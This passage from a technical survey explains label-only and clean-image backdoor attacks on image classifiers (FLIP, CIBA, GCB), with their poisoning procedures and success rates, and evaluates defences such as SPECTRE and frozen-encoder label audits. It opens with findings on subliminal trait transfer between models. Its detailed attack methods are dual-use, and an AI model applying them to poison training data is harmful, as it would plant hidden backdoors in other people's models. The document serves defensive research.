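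*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) traces the digit result to the same quantity that FLIP manipulates. Throughout training, the gradient from the three extra outputs points weakly but consistently in the direction that improves digit classification. Reducing this alignment made the student learn less about digits. A published countermeasure called liminal training also reduced the alignment, but not enough to stop the transfer.

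FLIP has to optimise the labels to create such an alignment. In subliminal learning it arises without this optimisation, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains that the teacher and student must start from the same weights, a condition that many users would not meet. softFLIP's students start from random weights that the attacker doesn't know.

Subliminal learning can also affect how a model represents pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 56 students trained only on numbers from teachers with a trait such as a liking for owls or crimson. In 53 of them, the representations of unrelated images moved closer to the trait. In the owl and crimson tests, the shift was similar when the teacher hated owls or crimson instead. The paper measured representations, so it doesn't establish that any picture would get a wrong label, with or without a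 trigger.

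## Attacks that choose the trigger to fit the images: CIBA and GCB

FLIP starts from a trigger the attacker has already picked, such as the faint wave, and searches for labels that will train a model to respond to it. The search can fail, as it did for the three recoloured pixels. An attacker who doesn't mind what the trigger looks like can instead find a feature that already varies across the training pictures, such as a colour tint, and relabel the pictures that show it most as the target class. The user's model then learns to associate the feature with that class, much as it would in a conventional attack. Later, the attacker edits a new picture to show the feature.

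The multi-label attack also relabels images that already contain its trigger, but that trigger is a group of objects, which is hard to add to an image. CIBA and GCB instead use features that an attacker can strengthen in almost any image.

### A score computed from one corner

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* illustrates the idea with the weather. If every training photograph taken on a cloudy day has the same false label, a model may learn to give that label whenever the sky is cloudy. The paper's attack, CIBA, uses a much cruder feature, a weighted sum of the pixel values in a small square in the bottom right corner, with fixed weights. In CIFAR-10 the square is 3 by 3 pixels, and the three colour channels share the same nine weights.

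The attacker ranks all the training pictures by this score and gives the top 5% the target label, which was "frog" in the CIFAR-10 experiments. That is 2,500 pictures, including some frogs whose labels stay correct. The ranking ensures that the attacker can relabel every picture that counts as having the feature. If there were more such pictures than the attacker could relabel, the rest would keep their correct labels and weaken the backdoor. The score is a plain weighted sum so that the network learns it easily instead of some other accidental regularity.

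To attack a new picture, the attacker changes the pixels in the corner until the picture scores as high as a typical relabelled one. The smallest change that does this is proportional to the weights. Suppose the square had only two pixels, with weights 2 and −1. A picture with pixel values 0.3 and 0.5 scores 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. Adding 0.4 to the first pixel and subtracting 0.2 from the second raises the score by 1, to 1.1. The paper also caps the size of the change to keep it hard to see, so a picture that starts far below the threshold may not reach it.

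The paper reports one success rate for test pictures that have the feature without editing and another for pictures that the attacker has edited. Both rates exclude pictures that really belong to the target class.

| Dataset | Network | Unedited pictures with the feature | Edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Two fully connected layers | 61.1% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 89.9% | 48.2% |
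| CIFAR-10 | Small vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the backdoor works better on unedited pictures than on edited ones. When 2% of the pictures were relabelled instead of 5%, most edited pictures failed to trigger it, but many unedited pictures still triggered it. This is a problem for an attacker who wants to choose when the model fails.

These results come from random weights. In a second version, the attacker tunes the weights so that ordinary pictures have similar scores and a small edit is enough to push a score across the threshold. Tuning raised the success rate for edited pictures and lowered it for unedited ones. The paper suggests that the tuned feature is more complicated and therefore harder for a network to learn. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the tuned weights cancel out over smooth areas and respond only to fine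 detail.

The relabelled pictures came from all the classes in similar numbers, with slightly more trucks than anything else, so a user wouldn't find the false labels concentrated in one class, as they would with FLIP. But the paper reports no tests against defences, and it says heavier data augmentation (random changes to the pictures during training) could disrupt the feature.

### Why clean accuracy falls

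The high success rate on unedited pictures also harms the attack. If 5% of the training pictures have the feature, about 5% of the test pictures have it too, because both sets come from the same source. The model misclassifies most of these test pictures, which the paper calls "natural poisoned images", even with no attacker involved.

The loss in accuracy is easy to estimate. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test pictures that aren't frogs, and 5% of them is 450. If the ResNet-20 classifies 89.9% of those as frogs, it gets about 405 wrong, or roughly 4% of the test set. It would have misclassified a few of them anyway. The paper describes the drop in accuracy from a higher corruption rate as "quite slight", but FLIP achieves a much stronger attack with a smaller loss.

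Xu and colleagues generalise this observation into a rule that clean accuracy falls in proportion to the corruption rate. FLIP's accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 roughly fit this rule. If it holds, an attacker who wants to keep clean accuracy high needs a feature that a network can learn from very few false labels.

### How GCB finds a feature

Xu and colleagues' attack, GCB (Generative Adversarial Clean-Image Backdoors), uses a neural network to search for such a feature, which must meet three requirements. It must already exist in some of the training pictures, since the attacker can't add it. A network must be able to tell pictures with it from pictures without it easily. And it must be irrelevant to the class, because using a feature that helps distinguish cats from dogs as the trigger would damage ordinary classification.

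The search uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, one network (the generator) produces pictures while another (the discriminator) tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. GCB's generator doesn't invent pictures from nothing. It receives a real picture x, the picture's true class, and a code c that is either 0 or 1, and it redraws the picture. A third network, the recogniser, looks at the redrawn picture and tries to work out which code the generator received. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

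L = L_GAN + λ · L_info

L_GAN is the usual GAN loss, which penalises pictures that don't look real. L_info is the average of −log Q(c | G(x, c)), where G(x, c) is the redrawn picture and Q is the probability that the recogniser gives to the correct code. L_info is 0.01 if Q is 0.99, and 0.69 if the recogniser can only guess (Q = 0.5). λ sets the balance between the two losses.

Each loss rules out an easy way to lower the other. The generator could make the code obvious by stamping a bright square on every picture with code 1, but real pictures have no such square, so the discriminator would detect it. It could get past the discriminator by copying every picture unchanged, but then the recogniser couldn't recover the code. To keep both losses low, the generator has to express the code through a difference that is easy to see and already occurs among real pictures.

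The true class helps meet the third requirement. Without it, the generator might signal code 1 by making every image look like a frog. The discriminator also receives the class, so it would flag a truck redrawn as a frog.

On most datasets the networks selected colour, which varies widely within every class. On handwritten digits, which have no colour, they selected features such as stroke thickness.

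Once the networks are trained, the attacker uses the recogniser to score the real training pictures for how strongly they show the feature, and relabels the highest-scoring ones as the target class. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a cat scores 0.9, a horse 0.8, a ship 0.4 and a car 0.2. If the target is "cat" and the attacker takes the top two, only the horse gets a false label. After the user has trained the model, the attacker gives the generator any new picture and the code 1, and it redraws the picture with the feature.

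Xu and colleagues tested the attack with parts of the system removed. With 1% of CIFAR-10 relabelled, the full attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 9% without the discriminator. Removing the information loss left the networks with no feature to detect, so Xu and colleagues relabelled the darkest 1% of pictures and trained the generator to make other pictures look like them. That version succeeded 43% of the time. They conclude that hand-designed triggers don't work, but they tried only one, and a person might choose a better feature than darkness.

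### A lower bound on success

A short inequality makes the reasoning behind GCB precise. Take fresh pictures of the kind that the attacker relabelled, and let ε be the share of them that the user's model fails to put in the target class. Let δ measure how much the generator's pictures differ from pictures of that kind. Formally, δ is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two kinds of picture assign to any one set of pictures. Then

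attack success rate ≥ 1 − δ − ε

To see why, consider the set of pictures that the model would put in the target class. A picture of the relabelled kind falls in this set with probability 1 − ε. By the definition of δ, a redrawn picture falls in it with probability at least 1 − ε − δ.

If the model misses 3% of the pictures with the natural feature (ε = 0.03) and δ is 0.05, the attack succeeds at least 92% of the time. With the same model and a less realistic generator, whose δ is 0.40, the guarantee drops to 57%. There is no guarantee once ε and δ add up to 1. An easily separated feature lowers ε, and a realistic generator lowers δ. The feature's irrelevance to the class isn't in the inequality because it protects clean accuracy, not the success rate.

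The bound gives only a minimum success rate, and GCB's measured success seems to have another cause as well. Xu and colleagues tracked a model during training and found that it classified nearly all redrawn test pictures as the target after four passes through the data, compared with eleven for a conventional *BadNets* attack. At that stage, the model was still slow to learn the false labels on the relabelled training pictures. If it performs as poorly on new pictures with the natural feature, ε is large at that point and the bound guarantees little, even though the attack already works.

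According to Xu and colleagues, this happens because the relabelled images show the feature to varying degrees, whereas the generator applies it strongly every time. The linear example of trucks and stripes works the same way.

### Results

Xu and colleagues tested GCB on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs, Tiny-ImageNet and the full 1,000-class ImageNet. In every test, the attacker aimed to make the classifier label images from all other classes as the target class. The main CIFAR-10 result is a 97.9% success rate with 0.5% of the labels in each non-target class changed (225 labels, or 0.45% of the whole training set). Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

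A separate test shows how the success rate depends on the number of relabelled pictures:

| Share relabelled | Pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 100% | 96.7% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 100% | 92.1% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 98.5% | 45.9% |

The 100% figure at a rate of 0.5% differs slightly from the headline figure of 97.9%, so the exact number depends on the run or on how Xu and colleagues count the rate. By either figure, GCB needs far fewer flipped labels than FLIP, which succeeded 58.1% of the time with 500 flips when it attacked every class.

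Fifty relabelled pictures are enough for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100, where they amount to one for every two classes. The success rate in the CIFAR-100 column doubles when the attacker relabels 500 pictures instead of 50. The labels therefore clearly matter, which answers the objection in *BackWeak* that an optimised trigger may fool even a model without a backdoor.

GCB also worked on four quite different networks, including a vision transformer, with success rates above 90% on every dataset in that test. The attacker doesn't have to guess the user's network, because GCB searches for a feature without using a classifier.

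An annotator would usually see only part of the dataset. When Xu and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of the training pictures, GCB still succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, where it lowered clean accuracy by 0.15 points, and 68.2% of the time on CIFAR-100. For FLIP, they measured 20.4% and 1.3%. The CIFAR-10 result is surprising because most of the pictures with the feature lie outside the attacker's share and keep their correct labels. If 500 pictures show the feature and the attacker sees 50 of them, the model learns from the other 450 to ignore it. GCB may overcome this because the feature is strong in the redrawn pictures.

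The same method works on models that don't choose among classes. In one test, the model output numbers describing a picture's colour. Relabelling 1% of the training data reduced the squared distance between its output on redrawn pictures and the attacker's target values from 0.296 to 0.029. Its error on clean pictures rose only from 0.0128 to 0.0141. In a segmentation test, where the model labels each pixel, the distance fell from 1.207 to 0.303.

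### Photographs with several labels

GCB has a somewhat lower success rate than the multi-label attack but preserves accuracy better. Xu and colleagues compared the two on Pascal VOC with 5% of the photographs relabelled. The "attacked category" is the category whose labels the attacker falsifies, and "precision" means average precision, which was also used to evaluate the earlier attack.

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean precision | Precision on the attacked category |
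|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 | Multi-label attack | 87.5% | 91.8% | 74.8% |
| VOC 2007 | GCB | 67.5% | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| VOC 2012 | Multi-label attack | 85.2% | 91.3% | 72.6% |
| VOC 2012 | GCB | 70.1% | 93.7% | 93.4% |

The multi-label attack's success rate is about 15 points higher than GCB's on VOC 2012 and 20 points higher on VOC 2007, although Xu and colleagues describe the gap as about 15 points. The rates also vary widely, with standard deviations of 13 to 14 points for the multi-label attack and 7 to 9 for GCB. GCB's real advantage is precision on the attacked category (last column), which is about 20 points higher than under the multi-label attack.

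### Why FLIP looks so much weaker here

According to Xu and colleagues, methods like FLIP often lose more than 8 points of clean accuracy to reach a 50% success rate, averaged over the six datasets. In one example from their summary plot, a baseline that changes 10% of the labels has a success rate of 50.9% and loses 8.6 points. Jha and colleagues reported 99.4% success with a loss of 1.7 points. Both results can be right because the experiments differ in several ways.

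The choice of source classes explains part of the gap, because Jha and colleagues' headline figure uses only trucks as the source, while GCB's comparison uses every class. But FLIP still reached 95.6% when tested on every class with 3% of the labels changed, so the choice of source classes can't explain most of the gap.

The datasets matter more. Xu and colleagues found that the earlier attacks worked only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and failed on digits, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. Averaging over datasets hides this, since an attack that always succeeded on three datasets and never on three others would average 50%. Raising the corruption rate to make it work on the others would lower accuracy on all six. Jha and colleagues had not tested FLIP on digits or traffic signs, and their Tiny-ImageNet result was already doubtful. They also merged CIFAR-100's classes into 20 groups, while the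 clean accuracy of about 70% in the GCB experiments suggests that Xu and colleagues kept all 100.

The third difference is the network. Xu and colleagues' comparison includes runs where the expert model didn't match the user's network, and FLIP mostly failed when the two designs were unrelated. With a closely related network on CIFAR-10 and 3% of the labels changed, their run of FLIP reached 86.3% success and 91.9% clean accuracy, somewhat weaker than the original result for all classes but of the same order. Their criticism is therefore sound as a claim about how widely FLIP works, but it doesn't show that the original CIFAR-10 results were wrong.

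Their re-test also gives the drop in accuracy on the source class, which the original paper did not report. When FLIP attacked a single class, average clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points, but accuracy on the source class fell by 13.3. This confirms that most of the damage falls on the class whose labels the attacker changes. For GCB at a corruption rate of 0.1%, the largest drop in any class was 0.5 points.

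The comparison also favours GCB because it can choose its own trigger. To reduce this advantage, Xu and colleagues built a version of FLIP with a trigger optimised using the method from *Narcissus*. This version succeeded 78.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 3% of the labels changed, well below GCB's success rate.

### Defences that failed and defences that worked

The defences that worked poorly against the multi-label attack did no better against GCB. Trigger synthesis failed, probably because GCB changes each picture differently, and STRIP detected nothing unusual. Pruning neurons left the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 unchanged. Compressing test pictures or shifting their colours slightly also left it between 98% and 100%, while lowering the model's clean accuracy by at least 8 points.

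Xu and colleagues then tested nine newer defences on CIFAR-10. Six left GCB's success rate at 100%. One of the six, anti-backdoor learning, looks for the training pictures that a model learns fastest, because a conventional trigger makes poisoned pictures easy to learn. It fails against GCB because the model learns the relabelled pictures slowly, even though it responds to redrawn ones. Two other defences reduced the success rate to 87.7% and 71.6%. The most effective, MSPC, cut it to 23.9% and kept clean accuracy at 91.5%. MSPC looks for training pictures whose predicted class stays the same when their pixel values are scaled. Averaged over all nine defences, GCB's success rate was 87.0%, compared with 53.2% for FLIP and 11.0% for *BadNets*.

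Training methods designed for noisy labels didn't help either. Five of them left GCB at 100% on CIFAR-10 and between 78% and 94% on CIFAR-100. These methods rely on label errors having no pattern and so being hard to learn, but GCB's errors follow a pattern chosen to be easy to learn. CleanLab, which flags labels that a model gives low probability, failed for the same reason. A model that has learned the backdoor from some of the false labels will give the others fairly high probability. The CleanLab result covers one tool in one configuration, and is weak evidence about checks that use a model with no exposure to the false labels.

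Some defences with access to trustworthy data did much better. With 2,500 correctly labelled pictures, a fine-tuning method called FT-SAM reduced GCB's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.8% and kept clean accuracy at 92.7%. SAU reduced the success rate to 5.4%, but four other defences in the same test left it between 78% and 100%. On CIFAR-100, a method that first learns features from the pictures without labels reduced the success rate to 1.3%, but clean accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. GCB resists most of the defences that Xu and colleagues tried, but a user with a few thousand reliable labels and the right method can remove it.

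### What the attacker needs when the model is in use

GCB's trigger has no fixed form, unlike a yellow square that someone can print and stick on a road sign. The attacker has to obtain the picture as a file, run it through the generator, and pass the redrawn version to the classifier. This is simple for someone who uploads pictures to an online service, but much harder against a car's camera, where the attacker would need to break into the system between the camera and the classifier.

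The generator also takes the picture's true class as input. An attacker who submits a few pictures can look at them and supply it, but would need their own reliable classifier to redraw thousands automatically. Leaving the class out hardly lowers the success rate, which was 98.9% on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the pictures relabelled, but it makes the pictures worse because the generator then tends to make them all look alike.

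Xu and colleagues measured this by redrawing all the pictures, keeping their original labels, and training a new model on them. The model reached only 14.3% accuracy on redrawn test pictures, compared with 93.9% for a model trained and tested on the originals. Getting a classifier to call a redrawn truck a cat means little if the picture no longer looks like a truck. When the generator was given the class of each picture, including the test pictures, accuracy was 91.2%, which suggests that most pictures stay recognisable. But the generator could have used the class to add clues, and the test can't separate those from what survived of the original.

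## Defences that use the model trained on the flipped labels

Many backdoor defences search the training images for a trigger, such as a pattern shared by many images with the same label. FLIP changes only the labels, so the images contain no added trigger for these defences to find.

Poisoned pictures are hard to detect from their pixels, even when they contain the trigger. Tran, Li and Mądry (*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, 2018) applied their detection method to the pixels of pictures with small coloured marks and found the signal too weak, because ordinary pictures differ so much from one another. The method worked far better on the features of a network trained on the corrupted data. The three defences that Jha and colleagues tested against FLIP all use such features. The user trains a model on the suspect labels, runs every training picture through it, and records the features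 from one of its later layers. The user then looks for pictures that stand apart from others with the same label, deletes them, and trains a new model on the rest.

Tran and colleagues expected a network to amplify the trigger in its features, since the trigger alone predicts the label. FLIP's training pictures contain no trigger, so the defences have to rely on whatever trace the false labels leave in the features of the flipped pictures. These features begin to merge with those of the target class.

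### Two groups, or one direction

Activation clustering, which failed to expose the multi-label attack, splits each class into two groups, usually with the k-means algorithm. K-means places two centres among the features, assigns each picture to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its pictures' features, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A small group among the pictures labelled "deer" may be mislabelled trucks, but k-means also returns two groups for a clean dataset, where they might be deer on grass and deer in snow.

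Spectral signatures, the method of Tran and colleagues, looks for a direction instead. It subtracts the class average from each picture's features h(x), finds the direction v in which the results spread out most, and scores each picture by how far it lies along that direction:

score of picture i = ((h(x_i) − class average) · v)²

The user deletes the pictures with the highest scores. Tran and colleagues assume an upper limit on the number of pictures the attacker corrupted, and delete 1.5 times that many.

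The method relies on a separate group stretching the class towards itself. If a share ε of the pictures is corrupted and the averages of the two groups are a distance d apart, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between them. When this is large enough, the line becomes the direction of greatest spread. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if

d² ≥ 6σ²/ε

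where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. With σ = 1 and 10% of the pictures corrupted, a distance of 7.7 is enough. With 2% corrupted, the guarantee requires 17.3, so it is harder to meet for small attacks.

Conventional triggers often increase a class's spread in one direction. When Tran and colleagues added images of aeroplanes with one altered pixel to the images labelled "bird", their measure of spread rose from 1,194 to 1,613 in the direction of greatest spread, but only from 1,116 to 1,207 in the second. In their experiments, deleting the highest-scoring images and retraining brought the attack's success rate to within one percentage point of the rate for a clean model.

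### Why SPECTRE estimates the clean spread first

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that corrupted pictures often stand apart in a direction in which ordinary pictures vary little, rather than in the direction of greatest spread, so larger variation in other directions hides them. Spectral signatures failed in this way against an attack that put between 64 and 256 pictures with an altered pixel into one CIFAR-10 class. The defence deleted clean pictures, and the retrained model was more vulnerable than one trained with no defence.

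An invented example with two features shows the problem. Suppose 900 pictures of deer and 100 pictures of trucks all have the label "deer". The deer are centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 10 in the first feature and 1 in the second. The trucks all lie at (0, 6), six standard deviations above the centre of the deer, and would be obvious on a plot. But over all 1,000 pictures, the variance is 90 in the first feature and only about 4.1 in the second, so the direction of greatest spread is the first feature. Because every truck is exactly average in that feature, spectral signatures gives the trucks a score of zero and deletes deer with extreme values of the first feature instead.

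One remedy is whitening, which rescales the features so that ordinary pictures vary equally in all directions. Dividing the features by their standard deviations among the deer alone, 10 and 1, leaves a variance of 0.9 in the first feature and 4.1 in the second. The direction of greatest spread now points to the trucks. Each truck scores 5.4², or about 29, while the average deer scores 1.4. The simplest method, dividing by the standard deviations over all 1,000 pictures, includes the trucks in the calculation and gives both features a variance of exactly 1, so neither stands out.

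The user doesn't know which pictures are deer, but robust statistics can estimate the centre and spread of a majority despite a corrupted minority. For example, the 100 trucks move the average of the second feature from 0 to 0.6, but the median only to about 0.14. SPECTRE uses a more elaborate estimator that covers all the variances and correlations at once. Its accuracy guarantee assumes that the clean features follow a normal distribution and that there are many more pictures than features. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 pictures, and Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 features for each, so they first reduced the features to a smaller number of directions. The estimate is unreliable if too many directions are kept, but keeping too few can discard the one that points to the corrupted pictures.

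The robust estimate also matters in theory. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which filtering without whitening can't reduce the share of corrupted data. In high dimensions, whitening with an ordinary estimate also fails, because every direction then has the same spread and the filter picks one at random.

SPECTRE's last step scores the whitened features, written h̃:

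score = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

Here Σ̃ holds the variances and correlations of the whitened features, I is the identity matrix, which Σ̃ would equal if every direction had a variance of 1, and ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction. Q gives more weight to directions with more variance, and α controls how much more. Tr(Q), the sum of Q's diagonal entries, only sets the scale. When α = 0, all directions count equally and the score measures distance from the centre, while at very large α only the direction with the most variance counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which in the example gives the second feature about 60 times the weight of the first.

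The compromise score helps when an attacker spreads the corruption over several directions. In one test, Hayase and colleagues corrupted 250 images, altering one pixel in half of them and a different pixel in the rest. The distance score missed 69 of the corrupted images, the single-direction score missed 97, and the compromise score missed 30.

### FLIP against the three defences

Jha and colleagues ran all three defences on CIFAR-10 with FLIP's labels and retrained the model each time. These are the success rates for the wave trigger, with clean accuracy in brackets:

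| Defence | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% (91.73%) | 99.4% (90.68%) | 99.8% (89.87%) |
| Activation clustering | 84.8% (91.68%) | 96.3% (90.78%) | 86.3% (90.42%) |
| Spectral signatures | 85.3% (91.54%) | 98.4% (90.84%) | 79.4% (90.40%) |
| SPECTRE | 0.2% (92.43%) | 1.3% (92.06%) | 1.7% (91.47%) |

At 1,000 flips, activation clustering and spectral signatures hardly change either number, so they probably removed few of the false labels. At 1,500 flips the averages are lower, but the standard errors over ten models are 7 to 8 points. Errors this large suggest that the defences removed the backdoor from only a few of the ten models.

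SPECTRE nearly eliminates the attack. It also restores most of the lost clean accuracy, which suggests that it deletes most of the false labels. The results for the corner patches are similar. At 1,000 flips, the attack's success rate is 96.0% with activation clustering, 99.6% with spectral signatures and 0.7% with SPECTRE.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering, the two weaker defences, did better against the three-pixel trigger, for which FLIP never produced a strong attack. At 1,000 flips, they cut the attack's success rate from 21% to about 2% and brought clean accuracy back above 92%. At 1,500 flips, spectral signatures still worked, but activation clustering left the success rate at 30%.

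Jha and colleagues report that SPECTRE stops FLIP, and they recommend it to anyone who trains on labels from outsiders, even if all the images are clean. They add that it also stops stronger attacks, which alter images too, and they leave getting past it to future research. Readers can still get the impression that nothing stops FLIP, because the headline results describe models with no defence and the defence tests are in an appendix. Dey and Islam write that they began their own project believing that existing defences were inadequate, and dropped that belief after reading the original paper. Two of FLIP's three authors, Hayase and Oh, also helped develop SPECTRE, so an independent test is useful.

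### What SPECTRE costs

Jha and colleagues don't report how many pictures SPECTRE deleted. Dey and Islam measured this in October 2026, using the wave trigger and 1,500 flips. They deleted the most suspicious 20% of the pictures under each label, or 10,000 of the 50,000 in total, and averaged the results over three retrained models.

| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, SPECTRE | Natural error rate | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, SPECTRE |
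|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 99.7% | 0.97% | 0.1% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Dog to cat | 94.7% | 51.3% | 6.1% | 89.3% | 89.1% |

The truck result confirms the original finding. But only 1,445 of the 10,000 pictures SPECTRE deleted had false labels, so it removed about six correctly labelled pictures for each mislabelled one. That may be why clean accuracy stayed below the 92.6% reached by a model trained on correct labels.

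On dog to cat, the same cut left about half of the attack, partly because the cut was too small. The attack adds 1,499 false "cat" labels to about 5,000 true ones, so 23% of the pictures labelled "cat" are wrong, and a 20% cut would leave about 200 of them even if the ranking were perfect. In the truck attack, false labels make up just under 20% of the "deer" class, so the same cut could remove them all if the ranking were perfect. The ranking was also worse for dogs and cats. Deleting half of every class with SPECTRE removed only 85% of the flipped labels.

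SPECTRE estimates the clean spread separately for each label, so its scores are hard to compare across labels, and the highest-scoring pictures have to be deleted class by class. When Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 highest-scoring pictures in the whole dog-to-cat dataset, 2,372 of them came from classes other than "cat", and only 23% of the flips were removed. Deleting the same number from the "cat" class alone removed about 80%.

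SPECTRE therefore does much better if the user knows the target class. When Dey and Islam supplied it for dog to cat, SPECTRE caught 83% of the flips and discarded 1,739 correctly labelled pictures. They didn't report a retrained model for this version, so its success rate is unknown. They assume that no defender knows the target class, but Hayase and colleagues' procedure includes a step that tries to identify it, and deletes pictures only from that class. The 10,000 deletions occur when the user treats every class as equally suspect. If the identification step works against FLIP, SPECTRE would delete far fewer pictures, but the October 2026 results don't show whether it does.

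The other two defences also discard many correctly labelled images. Dey and Islam calculated how many each method has to discard to catch 90% of the flips if it removes the same share of every class. They also tested a simpler method that deletes the images with the highest training loss, on the theory that false labels are the hardest for a model to fit.

| Method | Correct pictures lost, truck to deer | Correct pictures lost, dog to cat |
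|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never catches 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never catches 90% |
| Highest training loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |

Here "never" means that deleting half of every class was not enough. A real user couldn't choose these cuts, because finding the 90% point requires knowing which labels are false.

The loss does poorly because the user's model trains for 200 passes and by then fits nearly all its labels, including the false ones. Activation clustering looks surprisingly good here, given that it failed in the original test. The two results may be compatible, since a user who deletes a fifth of every class will catch false labels that a smaller cut would miss. But Dey and Islam didn't retrain models for this comparison, so it doesn't show that activation clustering stops the attack.

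All four methods also require training a model on the flipped labels before checking them. With SPECTRE, scoring the pictures took about two seconds, but the whole procedure took twice as long as a single training run. Checking the labels with a network that was not trained on them avoids the first training run and, in Dey and Islam's tests, required far fewer deletions.

### Defences that change the training

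A user could instead keep all the data and train in a way that limits the influence of false labels. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, propose a method of this kind called FLORAL. It trains a support vector machine with two classes, +1 and −1, which classifies a new input x by the sign of

Σ_j λ_j y_j k(x, x_j) + b

Here y_j is the label of training example x_j, k measures how similar two inputs are, b is a constant, and the weight λ_j sets how much example j counts. Examples with large weights mostly determine the boundary between the classes, so false labels on them do the most damage. In each round, FLORAL flips the labels of a random selection of the examples with the largest weights, then adjusts all the weights by one step using the flipped labels. Over many rounds, the model becomes less dependent on any single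 label.

Bal and colleagues prove that this process is stable. If the weights start close enough to an equilibrium between the model and the simulated attacker, and the steps are small enough, they stay near it and converge to it. The theorem doesn't limit how many predictions an attacker can change, and it doesn't rule out a backdoor.

The FLORAL experiments measure accuracy on ordinary test data. On 50,000 film reviews with 40% of the training labels flipped, FLORAL reached 86.4%, compared with 77.2% for RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on the same labels. But an ordinary support vector machine using RoBERTa's features reached 85.8%, so nearly all of the improvement came from using a support vector machine. With 10% of the labels flipped, all three reached about 90%.

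Bal and colleagues cite FLIP but state that their method, FLORAL, is for attacks without a trigger, and they report no success rate for a label-only backdoor. Good accuracy on clean data is weak evidence of protection from FLIP, because FLIP lowers clean accuracy by less than two percentage points at 1,000 flipped labels. FLORAL's simulated attacker also picks the labels that most affect the boundary between classes, which may not be the labels that teach a model to respond to a trigger such as a wave pattern.

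A certificate would offer a stronger guarantee, because it is a proof that no change to the training labels, up to a stated number, could alter the model's prediction for a particular input. Dey and Islam cite a 2025 paper by Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues that provides exact certificates against label poisoning for some network architectures. In principle, such a proof also covers backdoors, because it applies whatever the attacker's purpose. But a certificate for an ordinary picture of a truck doesn't cover the same picture with the wave trigger added, so the user would have to certify each picture as it arrived, against at least as many label flips as the attacker made. Dey and Islam tested neither these certificates nor FLORAL against FLIP.

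## Checking labels with a model that never learned from them

The detection methods in the previous section take their features from a network that has already trained on the false labels. A user can instead take features from a frozen encoder, a network that someone else trained on other pictures and that never learns from the suspect labels. Dey and Islam tested this idea against FLIP in an October 2026 preprint. They assumed the user has no labels known to be correct, doesn't know the trigger or the classes involved, and has no particular reason to suspect an attack. The user scores every training label, deletes the pictures with the most suspicious labels and trains a model on the rest.

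Their encoder is DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on web images without labels. The version used in most of their tests has 22 million weights and turns each picture into 384 numbers. Running it over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures took under five minutes, about 8% of the time needed to train the user's model once.

*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) had already proposed finding wrong labels by comparing each picture's label with those of similar pictures. It argued that a model trained on wrong labels can memorise them, so its predictions are a poor check on those labels.

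### Two ways to score a label

The first audit, neighbour disagreement, looks up the k pictures whose features are most similar to those of the picture under test:

score = (neighbours with a different label) / k

Dey and Islam used k = 20. Suppose an attacker relabels a picture of a truck as "deer", and its 20 nearest neighbours are 17 pictures labelled "truck", 2 labelled "automobile" and 1 labelled "deer". Nineteen of the 20 labels disagree with "deer", so the picture scores 0.95. With its correct label, it would score 0.15. The obvious cut-off is 0.5, above which most neighbours disagree. A picture of a dog relabelled "cat" can pass this test if the dog looks enough like a cat. If 11 of its 20 neighbours are labelled "cat", it scores 0.45.

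The second audit compares each picture with the average features of every class:

score = (similarity to the closest class average) − (similarity to the average of the labelled class)

Suppose pictures have only two features, which are (1, 0) for every deer and (0, 1) for every truck. Similarity is the sum of the products of matching features. A truck with the correct label scores 0, because its own class average is also the closest. A truck labelled "deer" would score 1 if the "deer" average were exactly (1, 0).

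But the user has to compute the averages from the suspect labels. With 5,000 real deer and 1,209 trucks labelled "deer", the "deer" average, rescaled to length one, moves to about (0.97, 0.24). The mislabelled truck's score drops to 0.76, still far above 0.

Dey and Islam's preferred version reduces this contamination by leaving out the 20% of each class farthest from the average, then computing the average again. In the example, the trucks make up 19.5% of the "deer" class, so all of them drop out and the score returns to 1. In the real dog-to-cat attack, false labels make up about 23% of the "cat" class, so some would remain.

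### AUROC and AUPRC

Researchers usually summarise a ranking like this with one of two numbers. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen false label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) measures how few correct labels appear near the top of the ranking. One way to compute it is to go down the ranking, note the share of labels so far that are false each time a false label appears, and average those shares. A perfect ranking again gives 1, but a random ranking gives only about 0.03 when 3% of the labels are false.

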